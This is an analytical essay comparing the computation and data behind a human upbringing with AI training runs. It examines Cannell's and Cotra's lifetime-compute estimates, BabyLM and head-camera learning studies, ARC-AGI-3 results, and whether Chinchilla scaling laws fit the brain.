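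Cannell picked 17 examples: eight brains or parts of brains and nine artificial networks. He called the choice "semi-random", guided by rough importance, and wrote that he had made it well before doing any calculations. Choosing early gives some protection against cherry-picking. But all 17 were successes of their kind, so the list included no system that used a lot of computation and learned little.

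The intelligence ranking is also Cannell's own judgment, not a measurement. He asked readers to imagine a committee of experts ranking the systems, then supplied the ranking himself. Few people would dispute his order for the six whole brains, but the number of synapses alone gives the same order, as the table shows, so we can't tell from these six animals whether multiplying by learning time improves the prediction. The learning times are also somewhat arbitrary. Cannell counts a cat's learning only until it matures at eight months, but a human's until age 30. If he counted three years for the cat, as he does for the raven, its P would be 1.2 × 10^22, and most of the gap between the cat and the raven would vanish.

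Artificial systems are even harder to rank. AlphaGo, which beat professional players at the board game Go, has a P of 5 × 10^20, which places it between the lizard and the cat. It is hard to say what would make that ranking right or wrong, and Cannell conceded that comparing such specialised systems directly is mostly meaningless. He put VPT near the cat because it can carry out the long chain of steps needed to make diamond tools in Minecraft. A reader who helped run a Minecraft AI competition rated it well below a cat, arguing that the real world is far more varied than a game and that VPT might just have memorised what human players usually do. Cannell replied that house cats don't see much of the world's variety either, but he withdrew a statement that VPT played as well as expert humans.

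He had better evidence from parts of the brain that do roughly the same job as an artificial network. Assuming the human language areas make up a tenth of the brain, he estimated their P at 10^24. GPT-3 and its successor in his table, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, had used 3 × 10^23 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and they had mastered grammar and a good deal of meaning. For vision, he ranked a network with a P of 10^21 somewhere between the visual cortex of an owl monkey, also at 10^21, and that of a human. If human visual cortex is also a tenth of the brain, its P is about 10^24, so the prediction allowed a thousandfold range and was a weak test. The language comparison is tighter, and those models used about as much computation as he would have expected.

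It is unclear whether any evidence could have counted against Cannell's model. The long-finned pilot whale, whose large cortex was already awkward for his theory, was a chance to test it. The whale matures about 50 per cent faster than a human, but it has enough extra neurons that its P should be at least equal to ours. Cannell left it out of the table and attributed its lack of technology to the open ocean, which is a poor place to learn and offers little opportunity to use tools. That may well be true, but it relies on a factor other than computation.

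The same happens in his account of human success. He sees the human brain as a primate brain that grew larger and trained for longer, without any special design, until people could reliably pass on discoveries through language. After that, each generation learned from a compressed record of what earlier generations had discovered. But a person born 50,000 years ago had about the same P as a modern physicist, so most of the difference between them must come from what they learned rather than how much they computed.

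The last row of Cannell's full table is a more extreme example. The computers that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum between 2018 and 2022 performed the equivalent of about 5 × 10^28 operations, 5,000 times his figure for a human, and learned nothing. This doesn't refute his claim, because mining isn't a learning system. But one can always call a learning system that computes a great deal and achieves little "not efficient enough", so such a system wouldn't refute his claim either.

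GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, after Cannell wrote, is a fairer test. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training it took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, twice Cannell's figure for a human. GPT-4 knew more facts than any person, but it couldn't do most people's jobs unaided. Cannell had allowed for this, since he described P as a constraint on capability and expected hardware to reach the brain's level a little before software did. That position is reasonable, but weaker than proportionality. It implies that a system with far less computation than a brain probably won't match one, and that a system with more might.

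### Cotra's factor of a thousand

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Ajeya Cotra, 2020), the best-known forecast to use lifetime compute, tries to estimate how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Its "lifetime anchor" starts from Carlsmith's middle figure of 10^24 FLOP and multiplies it by about 1,000, to 10^27, because Cotra expected machines to learn less efficiently than brains. She then gave less probability to the lowest values, and her final median for this anchor is about 10^28, according to Epoch AI's summary of the report.

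One of Cotra's reasons for the factor was that many AI models of the time already needed orders of magnitude more data than a person sees in a lifetime, and more data means more computation. Another was a brief investigation by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who compared human inventions with their natural counterparts. He found that the artificial versions usually take 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run, and 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Cotra thought that training an AI was more like making a thing than running it. Elsewhere in the report, she applied a smaller adjustment for running a model, and assumed that a transformative model would use 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times the brain's rate.

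Even with the extra factor, she gave the lifetime anchor only 5 per cent of the weight in her forecast. She objected mainly that it made transformative AI look too cheap to train. The most expensive training run of 2019, for the game-playing program AlphaStar, used about 10^23 FLOP, and plenty of companies could have afforded a run ten or a hundred times larger. She reasoned that if a run that size were enough, somebody would probably have done it. She gave 65 per cent of the weight to estimates based on scaling up artificial networks. Their medians range from about 10^32 to 10^37 FLOP, depending on how long a learner must wait for useful feedback.

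Byrnes argued in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* that the factor of 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's figure is an estimate of how many FLOP a computer would need to do the brain's work, so it already includes any inefficiency from doing that work on silicon.

He illustrated this with electricity. He assumed that a computer could perform 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule, so that 10^15 FLOP/s would draw 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. The 200 kilowatts is already an estimate for a human invention, so it would be a mistake to raise it to 200 megawatts on the grounds that human inventions are generally 1,000 times less efficient than natural ones. Byrnes's hardware figure was far too pessimistic (an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 FLOP/s on 700 watts), but this doesn't affect his reasoning.

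Byrnes went further and guessed that the factor should be well below one, at least after engineers had spent a few years improving the software. Carlsmith's figure is for a computer that simulates neurons, which in turn carry out some learning method. A programmer who understood the method could write it directly, without simulating neurons. Byrnes compared simulating the neurons to multiplying two numbers on a laptop by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. His other example is a ring of perhaps 30 neurons that produces a rhythm by sending a wave of activity around the ring. Simulating the ring means tracking every cell and connection, while a program could produce the same rhythm with one line, y = sin(ωt + φ).

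Byrnes is right about the double counting of hardware, but Carlsmith's conversion into FLOP doesn't cover Cotra's point about data, which is that a machine with a worse learning method than the brain's may have to study far more examples to reach the same level. Byrnes ruled out this case by assuming that human intelligence rests on a learning method quite unlike deep learning, that nobody has found it yet, and that somebody eventually will. A machine using that method would then need about as much data as a brain. He said he didn't fully believe these assumptions.

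So Cotra was estimating how much computation training would take with the methods of 2020, while Byrnes was estimating how much it would take with a method that didn't exist. His assumption also answers her objection that transformative AI would have been suspiciously cheap, since no company can use an algorithm that nobody knows, however much it spends. Developers in 2026 still use deep learning, so a factor above one is the safer assumption for their systems.

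### The largest training runs

The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, was for xAI's language model Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how many human lifetimes of computation several training runs equal under each of the three estimates.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | If a lifetime is 10^23 | If a lifetime is 10^24 | If a lifetime is 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
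| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4, larger model | 10^25 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 210 | 21 | 2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 640 | 64 | 6 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 5,000 | 500 | 50 |

Grok 4's training used as much computation as 50,000 human lifetimes if the brain's computation is at the low end of Carlsmith's plausible range, and as much as five lifetimes if it is at the high end. The training would amount to less than one lifetime only if the brain needs far more computation than he considers likely.

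The figures for the models are estimates too, because most developers no longer publish them. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's training computation from the chips and the training time. For other models it used test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tried it on models with known figures. Epoch marks the records in its database as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30, depending on how much information it has. Even if the figure for Grok 4 were 30 times too high, its training would still have taken more computation than the largest of the three lifetime estimates.

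Companies may well have done larger runs that nobody outside them knows about. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that pace it grows tenfold in about 17 months, so the tenfold gap between Carlsmith's central estimate and Cannell's matters less than it seems. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing power equal to 1.5 million H100 chips. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40 per cent utilisation, it could perform 10^24 FLOP in about half an hour and 10^25 in under five hours, provided the work divided neatly among the chips.

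Developers have therefore used far more computation than a human upbringing involves. If the resource claim means that AI reaches a human level of ability as soon as its training compute matches a lifetime's, this counts against it, since GPT-3 passed the lowest estimate in 2020 and GPT-4 passed all three. These training runs don't settle whether one lifetime's worth would be enough with a better learning method, as Byrnes supposes. They also don't rule out Cotra's factor. Grok 4 used 500 of Carlsmith's lifetimes, which is half of the thousand Cotra thought machines would need before she gave less weight to the low values.

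Any such factor also depends on the training methods in use at the time. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was later and more capable. OpenAI had found that extra work after pretraining improved its models more than a larger pretraining run did.

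## How much data a person learns from, and how much a model needs

The resource claim covers data as well as computation, and the gap between people and models is much wider for data. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that children can acquire a language from fewer than 100 million words. Language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many, and still do worse than people on many tests. The largest models use even more. DeepSeek's larger V4 model trained on about 25 trillion words, 250,000 times a child's 100 million.

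### Words, tokens and bits

Researchers often treat 100 million words as a ceiling on what a child has heard and read by about age 13, or 21,000 words a day. Estimates for adults are rougher. Cannell has given one of about a billion tokens, or 750 million words, from all sources, and another of 3 billion words by age 30, which includes the words people say silently to themselves. The higher figure would mean three words every second, day and night, which is faster than most people talk, so the table below uses the lower one. Even 750 million is generous, since it amounts to seven or eight hours of speech a day from birth.

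Cannell counts only vision as sensory data. He estimates that, after the retina compresses the image, the eyes send the brain about 10^7 bits a second, and he multiplies this by the 10^9 seconds in 30 years. He counts text at about 10 bits per token, so both kinds of data can be compared in bits.

| Learner | Calculation | Words | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child to age 13, words heard and read | 21,000 words a day × 4,750 days | 10^8 | 1.3 × 10^9 |
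| Adult to age 30, words heard and read | 10^9 tokens × 0.75 | 7.5 × 10^8 | 10^10 |
| Adult to age 30, signals from the eyes | 10^7 bits a second × 10^9 seconds | | 10^16 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^11 tokens × 0.75 | 2.3 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^12 |
| Instella-MoE (2026) | 7.1 × 10^12 tokens × 0.75 | 5.3 × 10^12 | 7 × 10^13 |
| DeepSeek-V4, larger model (2026) | 3.3 × 10^13 tokens × 0.75 | 2.5 × 10^13 | 3.3 × 10^14 |

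The companies with the strongest models don't publish their token counts, so open models have to stand in for them here.

Whether people or models seem to need more data depends on the unit. DeepSeek's model was trained on about 33,000 times as many words as a 30-year-old has encountered, which agrees with Kanan's "tens of thousands of lifetimes". But the 30-year-old has received 30 times as many bits as the model. At Cannell's rate, a baby's eyes would send as many bits in just over a year as DeepSeek's whole training text contains.

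Neither unit is really satisfactory. The number of bits in a stream depends on how well it is compressed. The retina removes a lot of repetition, but a child who looks at the same kitchen wall every morning still gets very little new information from it. Text contains some repetition too, but less, and people wrote it to pass on things they had already worked out. The sentence "Paris is the capital of France" takes up about 70 bits. The eyes send that many in seven millionths of a second, but nobody could learn the fact by looking at Paris. A toddler who has knocked over a few cups, though, knows things about liquids that are hard to put into words.

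Cannell ran into this difficulty when he estimated how much data the brain's language areas learn from. He got 6 × 10^10 bits counting only words, and 10^15 bits, more than 10,000 times as much, counting every signal that reaches those areas. GPT-3's training text falls between the two estimates, so by his figures GPT-3 could have had either far more data than the language areas or far less.

### Models raised on a child's ration of words

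A more direct approach is to give a machine about as many words as a child gets and see what it learns, as the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, has done since 2023. Entrants in its main track train a model on at most 100 million words, and those in a smaller track on at most 10 million. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that the rules limit the data but not the computation.

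One of the main tests, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar. A pair might be "The keys to the cabinet are old" and "The keys to the cabinet is old". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The best model in the first competition came within about 3 per cent of human performance, and *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* concluded that it had learned real grammatical rules.

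The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children must be born with constraints specific to language, because the sentences they hear are consistent with endlessly many grammars, yet they reliably settle on the right one. A network with no built-in grammar that gets close to human scores after training on 100 million words is evidence that a general learner can pick up most of the grammar from examples, as Cannell would expect.

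This result is weaker evidence than the score suggests. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviewed this research and found that models trained on child-like data generally remain below human level on tests of grammar. It also points out that models go through the data repeatedly, so ten passes over 100 million words give a model a billion words of practice, whereas a child hears each sentence once. The first two competitions allowed any number of passes because the organisers reasoned that people can go back to language they remember. Bazin and colleagues think nobody has justified that comparison. The third competition limited models to ten passes.

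Several winning models also learned by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides, but a listener hasn't heard the rest of the sentence yet. BLiMP may also make the task easier for models by pairing each incorrect sentence with a correct one, since people can tell that a sentence is wrong without that comparison.

The data isn't very child-like either. Only 39 per cent of the first competition's text was something a child could plausibly encounter, according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025). The 2024 winner mixed the official text with equal amounts from two outside collections, which left about 10 per cent of its data as speech addressed to children. The 2025 winner in the 10-million-word track used no such speech. Its designers changed which words the model had to guess as training went on, so that less of the training went to easy ones. *BabyBabelLM* also cites research in English, French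 and German in which speech addressed to children did not consistently improve a model's grammar. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track in English, Dutch and Chinese for the fourth competition, which will help show whether the findings hold outside English.

So a model can learn most of the grammar that these tests measure from a child-sized amount of text, read several times. BLiMP doesn't measure the other things a thirteen-year-old can do, such as follow a film, do fractions or persuade a parent to drop a punishment.

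### Cameras on children's heads

Other researchers have tried to supply what text leaves out by recording what young children see. For a collection called SAYCam, three children wore head-mounted cameras for about two hours a week, starting at around six months old. One child, known as S, had recorded 194 hours of video by 30 months, according to *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025).

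In the best-known experiment with this material, Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of S's video and the words people were saying at the time. The network, which had no built-in knowledge of objects or language, learned to match pictures with words. Given a word and four pictures from S's recordings, it chose the right picture about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A follow-up, *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025), used automatic transcription to get seven times as much usable data, so that the experiment could be repeated with all three children.

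The largest collection of this kind, BabyView, has 863 hours from 31 children, according to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026). But a single child who is awake for 12 hours a day has about 8,800 waking hours between the ages of 6 and 30 months. S's recordings cover 2 per cent of that time, and all of BabyView's recordings add up to about a tenth of it. Nobody has yet trained a model on a full childhood of visual experience, so poor results from these models don't show that a full childhood would be too little.

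*BabyVLM-V2* (2025) reports that a model trained on SAYCam did very badly on video from cameras worn by adults. The paper's explanation is that the SAYCam children lived in four homes, while 923 people at 74 sites recorded the adult video, from higher up and against unfamiliar backgrounds. This is reasonable but incomplete, because a toddler who has spent nearly all its life in one home can still recognise a cup at its grandmother's house, even when someone is carrying it at adult height.

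### Learning an unfamiliar game

Another way to compare people with machines is to set both a new task and count how much experience each needs. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs contests in this kind of learning, released 135 small video games for this purpose, described in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The games use no words or familiar symbols, only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

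The score for a level is based on the number of moves:

score = (moves by a typical successful human ÷ moves by the AI)^2

If people need 10 moves, an AI that needs 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that needs 100 scores 1 per cent. Thinking between moves does not lower the score, and later levels count for more than early ones.

People can solve all of the games, as the foundation says, but only in a limited sense. It tested 458 members of the public and kept a game only if at least two of the ten or so people who tried it finished. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games, which are the easier ones. Players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. In one game all ten players succeeded, and in another only two out of fourteen did. The standard for each level is also based only on people who completed it, so an average person would score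 well below 100 per cent.

The best AI model scored 0.5 per cent in March 2026, but by November several models scored close to 100 per cent. The first column below gives results under the foundation's standard setup, most of which Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*. The second column gives the scores listed in ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Standard setup | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
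| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The columns differ mainly in how much the model remembers. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, it also keeps its reasoning from earlier moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6's score tripled when it kept its reasoning and condensed long histories. A person playing a game can remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the higher scores seem fairer to compare with people's. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median tester on 96 per cent of levels. It wrote out each game's rules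 in its own shorthand and used them to plan.

Some of the earlier failures may have had little to do with learning. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gave one model the same opening level in several forms. When the model received the screen as a table of numbers, it used 200 to 300 moves and never finished. With a picture, it finished in 12 to 24 moves. With a picture, a description of the layout and the ability to write code, it finished in 6, while people need about 10. This was a single trial on one level. The foundation had concluded the opposite from its own tests, in which Opus 4.6 scored zero on one game without help and 97 per cent with a human-designed strategy. It reasoned that a model that could score 97 per cent was evidently able to read the screen. Both conclusions could be right, since different games are hard for different reasons.

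Practice is a more serious worry. The foundation suspects that developers' models had been trained on many puzzles like those in its two earlier tests. Gemini 3, for instance, used the standard colour numbering in its reasoning without having been given it. The private games in the new test are deliberately unlike the public ones, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of invented games of the same general kind. Most of the human testers had probably had practice too, from playing video games.

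### Why people need fewer words

One common explanation is that evolution had already trained the brain before birth. Cotra estimated that all animals with neurons performed a total of 10^41 FLOP over the course of evolution. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt calculated an upper limit of 2 × 10^40 FLOP by converting the energy the Earth has received from the Sun into computation at the efficiency of a human body. Both figures are more than 10^16 times Carlsmith's central estimate for a human lifetime.

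But very little of this could reach a newborn. Animals used nearly all of that computation to get through their own lives, and whatever they learned died with them unless others copied it. The genome can pass on at most 6 billion bits. DeepSeek's training text is about 55,000 times larger, so the genome can't hold nearly enough to replace the missing trillions of words.

The genome's six billion bits are still more than four times the 1.3 billion in a child's hundred million words. Its size therefore rules out inborn encyclopaedic knowledge but not an inborn grammar. Cannell argues more convincingly that an inborn grammar had too little time to evolve, because few genetic changes separate humans from their recent ancestors.

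The genome could easily hold a good way of learning. The design of a transformer fits in a few hundred lines of code, and a network's design greatly affects how much data it needs. Evolution may mainly have produced a better design, along with the crude detectors and rewards that Byrnes describes. If so, comparing evolution to pretraining is misleading, because evolution mostly produced a way of learning rather than the kind of knowledge a model gets from pretraining.

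People who are blind from birth learn to talk and reason as other people do, even though they miss nearly all the data in Cannell's count. This is strong evidence against another possible explanation, that 10^16 bits from the eyes make up for all the text a child never reads. Blind people still have touch, hearing and movement, which may well matter, but these carry far less data than vision.

Experiments with machines haven't found much benefit from pictures either. In the second BabyLM competition, no entry in the image-and-text track beat the organisers' baseline models, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024). The organisers thought current network designs were bad at combining the two kinds of data, so the poor results may be due more to the designs than to the pictures.

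Children also choose much of their own data. A child who wonders whether a spoon will fall again can drop it again, and one who doesn't know a word can ask. In some cases, choosing greatly reduces the amount of data a learner needs. Suppose a learner has to find the point on a scale of a million marks where "too cold" turns into "warm enough". If it can pick which marks to test, it can find the point in 20 tests by trying the middle mark, discarding half the scale and repeating. If somebody else tests marks at random and reports the results, it may need around a million.

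Most learning isn't that simple, and nobody knows how much of the human advantage comes from choosing what to learn from. The BabyLM results offer mild support for the idea that choosing helps, since letting a model's own predictions determine what it studies has helped more than having people arrange the material. Training a network on head-camera video tests the idea only partly, because the video records where the child chose to look, but the network can't look anywhere else and its predictions don't affect what it sees next.

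The last candidate is that the brain has a better learning method, or at least one that gets more out of each example. It certainly does more computation per word. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain performs 10^15 FLOP a second. A person who takes in a billion tokens over 10^9 seconds averages one token a second, so the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per token. DeepSeek's model used about 3 × 10^11, some 3,000 times less. The comparison is crude, because most of what a brain does has nothing to do with language. But it suggests that developers have been saving computation by using more text. That made sense while text was plentiful, and the formulas they used to choose a model's size favored it.

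Researchers have made progress when they tried to train models on less data. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from random starting weights for an hour and a half on about a thousand puzzles. It solved 44 per cent of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, where the player sees a few examples of a hidden rule and applies it to a new grid. It had seen the worked examples for the test puzzles but not the answers. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 it solved only 7 per cent. Faisal reported that by December 2026 another small model trained from scratch had reached 36 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. These models were trained only on puzzles, and it isn't clear that the same methods would work for general knowledge.

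Part of the gap also comes from the model's wider knowledge. DeepSeek's model learned far more facts from its 25 trillion words than any person knows, while a lawyer who has read 750 million words can't write a chemistry paper in Korean. Some of the extra text went toward this breadth, so a company that only wanted a model to do a lawyer's work competently might need less. How much less is unknown, because models seem to get much of their general reasoning ability from the same text.

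This leaves a better learning method as the most likely main explanation, though active choice may also contribute a lot. That explanation fits Byrnes's guess that the brain learns by a method nobody has found yet. It also fits the possibility that ordinary neural networks could learn from much less data if developers spent far more computation on each example.

### Starting the count from adulthood

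These comparisons count data from a person's birth, or from when a model's parameters are still random, but adults and pretrained models both bring earlier learning to a new task. Researchers use the term *in-context learning* for when a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. The model makes its predictions from text that now includes the examples, and it learned during pretraining to use the patterns in that text.

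By this measure, models in 2026 learn quickly. The best ones solve 98.5 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles from a handful of examples each. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that learns from few examples over a longer task. It plays the ARC-AGI-3 games without training on the test games. It tries a few moves to test a guess about the rules, records in a file which guesses held up and which failed, and reads the file later. It scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard using an open model and a single graphics chip.

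Defenders of current AI can therefore argue that it is unfair to compare a model's training data with what a person learns from in a lifetime, because pretraining takes the place of both evolution and childhood. On this view, a trained model should be compared with an educated adult facing something new. In that comparison, models do about as well as people on puzzles and small games, and they often use fewer moves.

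The reply is good for this kind of task, but it is less certain how far it extends. The ARC Prize Foundation argued in *ARC-AGI-3* that models reason well only where they already have plenty of knowledge and a computer can check the answers, and that human reasoning has no such limits. At the time, models scored below 1 per cent on its games. They have since improved greatly, but those games have a clear winning condition. An adult starting a new job has to learn from vaguer signs, such as a colleague's silence in a meeting, and remembers what they learned without rereading a file.

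The fair comparison also depends on the question. An employer who wants to know how many examples a model will need for a new task should compare it with an adult. The resource claim is about what it takes to produce that adult. Models learn quickly from a prompt only after developers have trained them on far more text than any child gets, and nobody has yet produced a model that can do this from a child's hundred million words.

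## Whether a brain fits the scaling laws of neural networks

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. If the brain is a large neural network that learns roughly as artificial ones do, such a formula should describe it too. The best-known one describes the brain badly, since it implies that a person has far too many synapses for the number of words they learn from and should be rather poor at language.

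### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average of −log P over the tokens a model has to predict, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss a perfect model would still have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little text. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling the parameters cuts A/N^α by about 21 per cent, and doubling the text cuts B/D^β by about 18 per cent.

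Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same amount of computation.

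*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a graph and refitted the formula. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the original paper's own advice. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded the results too much. The new fit (E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35, β = 0.37) brings the ratio back to about 20.

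Developers have since moved well away from that ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company also pays for computation whenever someone uses the model, so it often prefers to train a smaller model for much longer. DeepSeek's larger V4 model had about 670 training tokens for each parameter it uses at a given step, though only about 21 for each parameter it stores.

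### Putting a brain into the formula

Suppose each synapse counts as one parameter, and round a person's figures to 10^14 synapses and 10^9 tokens heard and read by age 30. With the published constants:

- Size term: 406.4 ÷ (10^14)^0.34 = 0.007
- Data term: 410.7 ÷ (10^9)^0.28 = 1.24
- Predicted loss: 1.69 + 0.007 + 1.24 = 2.94

The same calculation for Chinchilla gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. At that loss, a model typically gives the right token a probability of 14 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent at the brain-sized network's loss of 2.94. According to the formula, a network with 330 million parameters trained on 6.6 billion tokens would have the same loss as the brain-sized one.

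Both learners use about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so the formula implies that a brain gets much less out of the same computation. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives 2 × 10^15 tokens for 10^14 parameters, which would take 63 million years at one token a second.

Extra synapses can't make up for a lack of text. Even with infinitely many parameters, a network trained on a billion tokens has a predicted loss of 2.93. A network with 10^14 parameters would need about 350 billion tokens to match Chinchilla, which is a quarter of Chinchilla's training data but 350 times what a person gets.

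The result doesn't depend on the original constants. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fitted the same formula to smaller models and a different collection of text. The gap within each row can be compared directly with the older one, though the losses themselves can't.

| Source of the constants | Brain-sized learner | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
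| Hoffmann and colleagues | 2.94 | 1.94 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.89 | 1.97 |
| Qin and colleagues | 3.39 | 1.61 |

All these numbers come from applying the formula far outside the range of the evidence. Hoffmann and colleagues used models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens. The imaginary brain is about 6,000 times larger than their largest model and has less text than any of them, with only 0.00001 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fitted badly even for five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, where losses were up to 70 per cent higher than in other runs with similar computation.

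The formula also fits poorly at the other extreme, where *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) reports that none of its fitted curves matched very long training runs of a small model. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the exponents may not be universal, and that even the shape of the formula may be an artefact of how people fit it. The figure of 2.9 is therefore only an illustration, and if anything too optimistic, because an ordinary network with so little text per parameter would probably do worse than the formula predicts.

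### A better law or a bad comparison

A loss of 2.9 might be about right for people. Loss measures how well someone guesses the next piece of a web page, and a good lawyer may be bad at that. But the lawyer can write a sound contract after learning from a billion tokens, and a network with 330 million parameters can't. So loss is a poor guide to ability in people, or the brain learns by a method with a better scaling law, or it is a mistake to treat synapses as parameters and words as the data.

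In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes assumed for the sake of argument that the brain's method is quite unlike deep learning, and he saw no reason why the two should share scaling laws.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A universal compression theory for lottery ticket hypothesis and neural scaling laws*, estimated how much faster error would have to fall with more data to match a child's learning. They assumed that a model's error falls in proportion to D^−0.1, where D is the amount of training data, and that it takes about 10^12 tokens to reach human ability in language. For a child to reach it with 10^8 tokens, 10,000 times fewer, error would have to fall in proportion to about D^−0.15. Halving the error would then take about 100 times as much data, instead of about 1,000 times.

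They also proved that, for sufficiently smooth functions, you can shrink a huge dataset to a tiny weighted selection of its examples and leave the training almost unchanged. So scaling laws can be improved in principle. But their method needs the whole dataset to work out which examples to keep, and a child never has the trillion words to select from.

*Physical Foundation Models* (2026) takes the comparison with synapses literally and concludes that human-level AI may need 10^15 parameters or more, since real neurons are more complicated than artificial ones. By the 20-token rule, a model that size would need 600 times as much training text as DeepSeek used. The achievements of existing models with about 10^12 parameters are evidence against this estimate.

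*From generative AI to the brain* (2025) uses the scaling law to estimate how long a larger human brain would take to train. A brain twice the normal size should be trained on twice as much data, which takes four times the computation. The paper concludes that if a normal brain takes 15 years to train, the larger one would take 60. But a brain with twice as many synapses also does about twice as much computation each second, so its training should take about 30 years.

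Real animals don't follow even that gentler rule. By Cannell's figures, a human has 200,000 times as many synapses as a honey bee but spends only about 1,000 times as long learning. A human also takes in more data each second, so the mismatch is less serious than it would be if the amount of data depended only on time.

### Cannell's accounting in bits

Cannell measures a system's storage capacity and the data it learns from in bits, and proposes that the two are of the same order of magnitude in successful learners. He reasons that in the worst case, when the data contain no patterns, a general learner would have to store everything, which it couldn't do if it had much less capacity than data.

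The table gives some of his figures, which assume about 5 bits per synapse and count only vision as a person's data. It also includes DeepSeek's model, at 4 bits per parameter and 10 bits per token.

| Learner | Capacity (bits) | Data (bits) | Data ÷ capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network that reads handwritten digits | 4 × 10^8 | 5 × 10^6 | 0.01 |
| Roundworm | 10^5 | 10^8 | 1,000 |
| Honey bee | 10^10 | 10^12 | 100 |
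| Cat | 10^13 | 10^13 | 1 |
| Chinchilla | 2 × 10^12 | 10^13 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4, larger model | 6.4 × 10^12 | 3.3 × 10^14 | 50 |
| Human | 10^15 | 10^16 | 10 |

Counted this way, the human brain looks ordinary. Chinchilla had two million times as many tokens per parameter as a person has per synapse, but measured in bits, a person has slightly more data relative to capacity than Chinchilla did. Cannell called the match "a shockingly good fit" and thought it undermined the usual view that deep learning wastes data.

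"Of the same order" is too strong, because the ratios in the table run from 0.01 to 1,000, a factor of 100,000. He treats the digit-reading network as a success for his rule because engineers can remove most of its connections without harm, as one would expect if it had spare capacity. But this means he is counting a network that breaks the rule as support for it.

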